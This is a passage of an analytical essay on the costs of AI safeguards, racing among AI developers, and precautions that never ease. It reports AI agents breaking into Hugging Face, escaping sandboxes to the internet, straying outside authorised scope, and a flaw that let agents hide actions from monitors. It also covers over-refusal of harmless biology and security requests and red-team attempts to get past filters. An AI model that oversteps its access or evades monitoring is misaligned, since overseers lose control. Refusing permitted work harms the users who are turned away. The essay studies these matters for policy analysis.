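| Extra computing | (Computing with the safeguard − computing without it) ÷ computing without it |
| Delay | Release date with the safeguard − release date without it |
| Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests |

Delay is the hardest of these drawbacks to measure, because nobody can observe when a model would have come out without the safeguard. Developers can also reduce one drawback by accepting more of another. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Users got the model sooner, but the safeguards blocked more of their harmless requests.

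### What safety training does to test scores

A developer can train a model to behave more safely or put a filter around it. Training changes the weights, so it can damage abilities unrelated to safety.

Early evidence came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the first comprehensive study of the resulting damage, by Lin and colleagues, found that models became worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after the training, but some of the loss remained.

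Later researchers studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) used safety data to retrain models that reasoning training had made less safe. One dataset, DirectRefusal, taught the models to refuse harmful requests. It made them safer, but it lowered the reasoning accuracy of a DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights by 15.16 percentage points and that of another model, LIMO, by 14.64.

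A second dataset, SafeChain, also weakened the models' reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspected that it might harm the DeepSeek model's reasoning less, because a larger DeepSeek model had produced the examples. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less in that model than in the others, and less than the DirectRefusal results would suggest.

These losses are large, but they come from one recipe, in which safety training follows reasoning training. Other recipes cause smaller losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, and a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that training a model to reason can severely damage its safety. Part of the safety tax on reasoning models therefore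 comes from repairing damage that their reasoning training did.

### The same model with and without its filters

A filter doesn't change a model's weights, so its drawbacks are easier to isolate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different filters. Fable 5.1, released for general use on 1 September 2026, has filters that block high-risk requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

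Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model performs by typing commands to a computer. Many of the tasks involve engineering or science, including computational biology. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 60.9% of the time and Fable 5.1 succeeded 55.8% of the time. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

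The gap between the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was only about 3 points. The change may be noise, but a gap like this can widen even if the filters stay the same. When a filter blocks a request, Fable usually passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the tasks it passes on, the loss is

lost score = share of tasks diverted × (main model's success rate − older model's success rate).

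Suppose a filter diverts a tenth of all tasks to an older model, which would succeed at 40% of them. If the main model would succeed at 50% of those tasks, the filter lowers the overall success rate by 1 percentage point. If a new version would succeed at 70%, the same filter lowers it by 3 points. The loss from an unchanged safeguard can therefore grow as the main model improves.

The filters lowered the score less on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office, data and web tasks. Of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, they diverted 11 to the older model, Opus 4.8, and ended another four, which Anthropic counted as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%. If all four had succeeded, it would have scored 79.0%, still below the 80.6% that Claude Opus 5 achieved without filters. The diversions probably had little effect on the score, because Opus 4.8 scores 79.9% on this test by itself.

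Filters also use computing power. Anthropic's cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe checks the model's internal activity on every request, and only the requests it flags go to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. Suppose the probe adds 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, and the second model would add 20% if it checked every request. If the probe flags one request in twenty, the total overhead is 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2%.

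### Why a low average can mislead

Anthropic also tests how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when developers accessed it directly and 0.34% on claude.ai, where it receives standing instructions about safety. Those instructions raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%.

Suppose one in every 100 sensitive requests is harmful. For every 10,000 such requests, the instructions would prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause about 34 needless refusals, or about seven refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Many people would accept that trade-off for questions about weapons, though perhaps not for questions about medicines.

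However, Anthropic ran these tests without its production filters, the safeguard that biologists complain about. The 0.34% rate at which Fable 5.1 turned away harmless questions therefore doesn't include any that those filters would block.

The rate also depends on whether one counts sessions, attempts at a task or single turns. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild whole computer programs, the filters switched Fable 5.1's work to another model in under 1% of turns, but at least once in 72% of attempts. A long task has more chances to set off a filter. If each turn has a 0.5% chance, a task of 250 turns has a 71% chance of at least one interruption.

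These interruptions also make a model hard for outsiders to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, shows a rate of 100% on ProgramBench for the earlier Fable 5. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate that model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. The filters therefore blocked some of the evidence that people would need to judge the filters themselves.

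A filter that rarely refuses ordinary traffic can still wrongly flag many questions in a specialist field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on an earlier generation of its filters, reports that they refused no significant amount of ordinary traffic. It also reports that they wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general academic test, but 26.05% on GPQA, a much harder science test.

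Both findings can be true of the same filter. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of 10 million harmless requests a day, it blocks 40,000. If 100,000 of the 10 million concern advanced chemistry and the filter blocks 26% of those, then 26,000 of the 40,000 blocked requests concern advanced chemistry.

| Harmless requests | Number a day | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chemistry | 100,000 | 26,000 | 26% |
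| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 14,000 | 0.14% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.4% |

The filter blocks about one in four of the chemists' requests and about one in 700 of everyone else's. The average hides this difference, so the developer could publish it in good faith and still be surprised by the chemists' anger. Running a larger filter takes more computing but can help the chemists, since *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger filters generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry.

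### Biologists and the safety margin

Anthropic chose to block requests to Fable 5 unless they look very clearly safe. It says this "safety margin" blocks many harmless uses that it would prefer to allow, and that it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In a post about the biology filters, Anthropic says it knew they would frustrate legitimate biology users but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

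NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected complaints from early July 2026, including a screenshot from the physician Derya Unutmaz that appeared to show the model refusing to list ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Screenshots can prove that a block happened but not how often blocks occur. One user who asked about mitochondria still got a basic answer, along with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message.

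A biology researcher describes a more detailed case in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). His colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how saponin, which breaks open human cells, helps laboratories remove human DNA from patients' samples so they can look for microbes. On 24 September the researcher reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had refused the question on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four models with openly available weights all answered it. Quick scored the best open models' reports at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The refusal cost half as much as the answer from DeepSeek's open model, which cost five cents.

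This was one question, graded by the person who asked it, so it is weak evidence of which model is best. But it does show a restriction with almost no benefit, because anyone with five cents could get the answer elsewhere. The bede.im post also calls Claude's filters erratic. In the same week, Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of a genetic sequence) and freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses, so its filter is poorly targeted, however strict it is on average.

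Some of the filtering is harder to dismiss. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* ("Can AI help create biological weapons?") describes five cases of pathogen or toxin research that Anthropic had flagged. In one, researchers used Claude to plan experiments on mutations that might help a severe form of bird flu adapt to mammals. Anthropic did not accuse anyone of planning a weapon, but it said the researchers in every case had tried to get around its restrictions. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many or all of the experiments were basically ordinary biology.

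Even if Andersen is right about the purpose of the work, the filter was not necessarily wrong. The same knowledge of mutations can help someone track a virus or make it more dangerous, and a filter cannot reliably tell from a request which of these the person intends. One answer is to give vetted researchers access, and Anthropic has a programme for life scientists. This replaces some refusals with paperwork, which is hardest on students and people outside large institutions.

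A better filter can reduce both errors. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of AI screening for genetic sequences, tested three Claude models on a mix of toxin and harmless sequences.

| Model | Toxins it refused to handle | Harmless sequences it refused to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8. It also refused slightly more toxins, but that difference could be due to chance. Sonnet's extra caution therefore added very little protection. Haiku 4.5 never refused a harmless sequence in this way, but it didn't refuse any of the toxins either, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a safeguard works well.

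In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist worries that a government could require filters like Fable 5's original ones on every future model. The writer says those filters could block questions about one's own health or undergraduate coursework. The scenario is speculative, and the piece is openly hostile to Anthropic. But under such a requirement, a company that can now change its filters quickly would have to wait for the law to change.

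### Safeguards that block safety work

Many people who ask about attacks are trying to stop them. After Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic later eased part of what had looked like the start of a ratchet, in which an incident led to a new safeguard and a new burden. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks fewer defensive tasks than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. It also blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely to need such searches. Anthropic says that on cyber tasks the filters catch, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus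 4.8, so a security team with a legitimate task of that kind gains little from the newer model.

The restriction does withhold a dangerous capability. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote fully working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's filters and never obtained a complete working exploit from that model alone. These results come from Anthropic and a contractor it chose, but they are evidence of a benefit to weigh against the harm to the security teams that the restriction blocks.

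Content moderators have a similar problem, because they need a model to read abusive material so they can remove it. *GMP* (2026), a test of how well models moderate content, found that GPT-oss 20B, an OpenAI model with open weights, failed to respond to over 90% of the items, usually returning nothing. The paper attributes this to strong safety training and leaves the model out of its main analysis. A moderation team would have to use a different model, and any abuse missed because of the switch would be part of the harm done by the safeguard.

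### Can a safeguard cost less than nothing?

Safety training doesn't have to make a model worse. People who hire a programmer want someone who respects limits, admits when a job is unfinished and leaves other people's files alone. They want the same from a model, and so do safety researchers. Training a model in these habits could make it both safer and more useful.

Results on FrontierCode, a programming test, suggest how this could happen. The test fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is helpful. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 solved more of the problems correctly but also made more small changes nobody had requested, so its overall score fell. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief helped reduce these changes. Keeping to the assigned task matters for safety, and here it would also have raised the score.

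This argument is plausible and has one suggestive example, but it includes no measurement showing that safety training made a model more capable. The usual definitions of the safety tax would also hide such a gain. The survey on trustworthiness defines the tax as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, counts any fall in the reasoning score as a tax and any rise as no tax.

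Counting gains as zero can even produce a tax where none exists. Suppose safety training has no effect on ability, and each test score varies by about 2 points through chance. Half of all comparisons would show a gain, recorded as zero, and half a loss, recorded in full, so the average recorded tax would be about 1.1 points. Ignoring errors in one direction biases the result, as it does when a level of protection can only rise.

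The answer also depends on what would have happened without the safeguard. The filters lower Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points compared with Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic says that its biology safeguards enabled it to make the earlier Fable 5 available in other fields. If Fable 5.1 would not have been released without filters, the public's alternative among Anthropic's models might be Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, 3.5 points below the filtered Fable 5.1. Anthropic has an interest in describing its filters this way, and a critic could reply that narrower filters would have been enough for release.

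### What happens when safeguards accumulate

One filter that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests may seem tolerable. If a developer has *n* filters that each block a share *f* of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Ten filters that each block 0.4% of harmless requests would together block 3.9%, or about 393,000 of 10 million a day, compared with 40,000 for one filter. Delays also add up if the developer runs safety tests one after another. Three tests that take three weeks each then hold up a release for nine weeks, instead of three if the developer runs them at the same time.

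Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1's filters make serious misuse harder by switching some conversations to an older, less capable model, but that model behaves slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on some of Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour.

Filters that make the same mistakes block fewer harmless requests in total than filters that make different ones, but they are harder to remove. Suppose three filters all block the same 40,000 harmless requests a day. Switching off any one of them would free none of those requests, so a reviewer who tested the filters one at a time would see no benefit in removing any of them and would keep all three. Switching off all three would free all 40,000. To measure this effect, she would have to switch off several filters together in a controlled test and also check how many harmful requests got through.

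## Does competition make AI developers drop safeguards?

If a safeguard delays a model or makes it refuse more requests, rivals without that safeguard gain an advantage. Competition might therefore stop AI developers from accumulating needless safeguards, but it might also make them drop necessary ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, citing competition. A few months later, while still competing, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training.

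### A race where only the winner's precautions matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

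A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, skill matters more than dropping precautions.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has raised the risk of disaster by ε for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

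*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

That level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the table, *K* stands for *en* − *e* + 1, and Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up. The best team can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, because above that the runner-up would gain by choosing a lower one.

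| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster when μ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) |
| Only its own | *c*/*K* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

The risk formulas hold for μ up to *en* when teams know nothing, up to *K* when they know only their own capability, and up to *e* when they know everyone's. Above those values, the risk is zero in the first case and *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) in the second. In the third, it is the formula in the table plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ). With μ = 2, the risks are as follows.

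| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. Surprisingly, information makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's have no reason to do either. Adding teams lowers the risk only when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. If μ, the importance of capability, is 5 and *e*, the level of enmity, is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

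Armstrong and colleagues described a "ratchet effect" that might lead teams to this equilibrium. Each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others, which is the reverse of a precautionary ratchet.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. Teams in the model compete in a single race with one winner, while real developers release a new AI model every few months and can change their precautions between releases. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but some real customers will pay for an AI model that leaves their files alone. The model also leaves out regulation and lawsuits, which real developers can face.

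The most important assumption here, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster harms every firm equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bleaker model of such a disaster, in which developers race no matter how large it would be. For example, if a rival would launch an equally risky system anyway, a developer that waits faces the same disaster and also loses the prize, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. But if an accident mainly hurts the developer that caused it, that developer has a selfish reason to be careful.

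### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

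Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, a single company could not meet the requirements planned for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened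 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic moved its more demanding future safeguards to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt those only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It did not remove any safeguard it was already using. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to make a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

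In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always said Anthropic might give up key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund found such a clause in a footnote. In the policy's first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

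The text allowed the change, but few people had read the footnote, and Anthropic's staff seem to have encouraged the belief that the policy was a stricter commitment. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

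### Was the pledge too rigid, too lonely or too expensive?

Rigidity is part of the explanation, since Anthropic came to think that specifying safeguards for models several generations away was "overly rigid". The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. But when its tests were unclear, Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway. And the pledge was much looser than the Delaney Amendment, which only Congress could change. Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, and the policy already had a clause for lowering safeguards.

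The burden of safeguards alone does not explain why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, either. The safeguards it had already adopted took a lot of work, but Anthropic called that burden reasonable and kept them. It gave up the pledge before ever having to pause under it, so the burden that worried it was one it had only predicted.

Most of that forecast loss came from being the only company to bear it. In the five-team race where nobody knows anyone's capability and *e* is 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one team raises its level to 0.9 and the others don't, its chance of winning falls from 20% to just under 5%, while the risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. This is essentially Anthropic's argument, that a developer acting alone gives up much of its chance of winning and makes the world barely safer.

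The arithmetic leaves out how others might have responded to a pause. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. They also point out that a company that believes the problem is collective should be pressing harder for regulation than Anthropic was. A company that wants to keep growing also has an incentive to blame competition.

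Still, what Anthropic kept and dropped fits its explanation fairly well. It kept the safeguards it could maintain alone and made the more burdensome ones depend on what its rivals do. But Anthropic would probably have had to revise its safeguards against the best state hackers even without competitors, because RAND expects that protection to need help from national security agencies.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

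OpenAI had written a similar exception into its rules ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

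The clause is sensible in that refusing to give dangerous instructions protects hardly anyone if a rival's model will provide them, as with the biologist's question about saponin. But a developer that wants to release its model will find it easy to believe that it adds little to the risk. If every developer adopted the clause, the others would only have to be slightly more careful than the least careful one. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards pushes developers toward stronger safeguards, but it applies only when matching them requires little sacrifice.

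### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, could be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's framework. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

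A month later a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| What OpenAI held back | What it wanted before resuming | What happened |
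|---|---|---|
| Training of models intended for release | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Evidence from smaller runs that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked | Resumed on 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models in September | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
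| GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting its safety standards | Still held back on 18 November |

The August date comes from OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press reported the condition for ending the September pause. Each pause had a condition for ending, which a precautionary ratchet lacks. But none of the conditions was a number or a test that an outsider could check, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had met them.

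Before OpenAI resumed training frontier models in October, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

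Anthropic also slowed down. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later resumed most of them.

OpenAI reported that these precautions brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters the company also had to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. So OpenAI accepted the delays and extra computing while expecting others to catch up.

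This counts against the simple prediction that competition always weakens precautions. It is roughly what we would expect once we drop the assumption that a disaster harms every firm equally. The Hugging Face attack was a much bigger problem for OpenAI than for its rivals. The company had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating it and other AI companies. A firm in that position may protect itself by pausing. The theory still applies to a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, the kind Anthropic's pledge addressed.

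The two pauses in OpenAI's training were also short, lasting about 25 days in total, and the company began releasing Astra between them, in September. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 5 November announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a new model for security work, made while GPT-6.1 Astra was still shelved. The pauses show that a leading developer will pause training for weeks for safety, at least after an embarrassing accident. It is unknown whether one would pause for a year, as Anthropic's old pledge might have required.

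Some of the stricter safeguards have remained in place after the pauses ended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage. It concedes that the new requirements slow the company's releases.

### What changes when a rule binds everyone

In the race model, a rule for everyone works far better than one team's promise. Suppose a regulator makes all five teams adopt the safety level of 0.9 that put one team at such a disadvantage when it acted alone. Every score falls by the same amount, so each team still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 10%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.18, so teams should welcome the rule even though it would be foolish for any of them to take the precaution alone.

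Existing laws are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that it requires quarterly reports on those risks. Every large developer has the same duty to disclose, so disclosure puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. But the law does not set a minimum level of protection comparable to the 0.9 in the example, so a company can still publish a weak framework.

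Disclosure could even backfire, if the race model is right about information. A report that reveals how close a rival has come gives the leader a reason to hurry. Reports about safeguards are less of a problem, because knowledge of capabilities is what makes the race more dangerous in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement.

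On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they agreed to four layers of protection:

- controls on what their models can do, including safeguards against unintended hacking
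- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing, so a company could look for a lenient auditor. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which governments might later write into law.

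The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether its safeguards are any good, because each company is setting its own internal standards.

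Some developers want to coordinate how fast the industry advances. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Neither company promised to slow down alone, which is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge. An agreement on pace does little if one strong competitor stays out, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

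Rules that apply to every developer also have drawbacks that the race model omits. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that work as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Google can easily afford a $10 million audit, but the same audit could bankrupt a company with 20 employees. Common rules also weaken the incentive to remove useless safeguards. If only one developer runs a pointless three-week test, it falls three weeks behind its competitors and has a strong reason to check whether the test is worth running. If the law makes every developer run it, nobody falls behind, and the test can last for years before anyone checks.

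## Do precautions that never ease lose credibility and get abandoned wholesale?

A precaution that outlasts its purpose wastes people's time, and some critics of precautionary ratchets think it also endangers the useful rules around it. They expect people to stop believing in the precaution and comply with it less, until somebody repeals it along with rules that were still worth having. If the critics are right, even someone who cares only about safety should want precautions to ease once they are no longer needed.

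Once a precaution has outlived its reason, three more things have to happen before people abandon precautions wholesale. They have to stop believing in the rule, stop obeying it, and give up other rules along with it. But people may go on believing in a pointless rule, and they may obey a rule they don't believe in, as many airline passengers presumably did when screeners told them to take off their shoes. Legislators may also repeal one bad rule and keep the rest. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all three would happen about a third of the time.

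When a permanent precaution is abandoned wholesale, the reason may be that it cost too much or was too intrusive, that a new government disliked it, or that the threat changed. These causes explain most of the well-known cases better than permanence does.

### An alert that never reached green

In 2002, after the September 11th attacks, the American government introduced a colour-coded terror alert with five levels, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). When the Department of Homeland Security announced a review of the system in 2009, FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted that the level had never fallen below yellow. The level last changed in 2006, after the discovery of the plot against transatlantic airliners that also led to the limit on liquids. According to the Associated Press (2009), the department raised the aviation level from yellow to red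 and then lowered it to orange, where it stayed.

The task force that carried out the review presented its findings on a conference call, recorded in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*. Fran Townsend, one of the two chairs, said members felt that the alert "goes up, but it doesn't necessarily have a system for going down", which is close to a definition of a ratchet. A council member said that New York and Washington seemed to have been at orange since 2001, and that this undermined the importance of the level. William Webster, the other chair, answered that he thought most of the country was still at yellow, so even the people reviewing the alert were apparently not quite sure of its current level.

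The task force's report, as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*, found public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The alert fits the start of the chain well, because it could not come down and people did not believe in it.

But there were other possible causes besides permanence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* described the alert as a source of jokes and political controversy, and Truthdig suspected that the Bush administration had abused it for political ends. The alert was also vague, so a family in Ohio that heard the country was at yellow didn't learn who was in danger or what to do.

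The task force found that the alert had worked reasonably well for police, fire services and other institutions, which had agreed with the department on what each level required of them. The level was just as stuck for them as for the public, so permanence alone probably did not ruin the alert. A warning that never falls can apparently stay useful to people who know what to do about it. It is impossible to tell whether the public complied less, because the alert required little of them except vigilance.

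The task force split evenly on whether to keep a colour scale at all. It agreed that any scale would need substantial reform, with three levels instead of five and blue ("guarded") as the normal state. Webster said that whoever wanted to keep an alert raised would have to justify it. More than a year later, in November 2010, an archived Department of Homeland Security page, *Homeland Security Advisory System*, still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines. The department seems to have found it easier to design a new system than to lower the alert by one level under the old one.

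The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) announced the replacement that April. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters that the old scale had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics", according to The Washington Times (2011). The new alerts had two grades, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert had a set date on which it would expire automatically (Taylor, 2011, *USA transitions to National Terrorism Advisory System*).

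The task force had concluded that the country still needed a separate warning system for terrorism, and the government replaced the part that had failed rather than abandoning the system wholesale. A change of administration probably helped, since Napolitano was reforming a system her predecessors had built.

### Three false alarms in four

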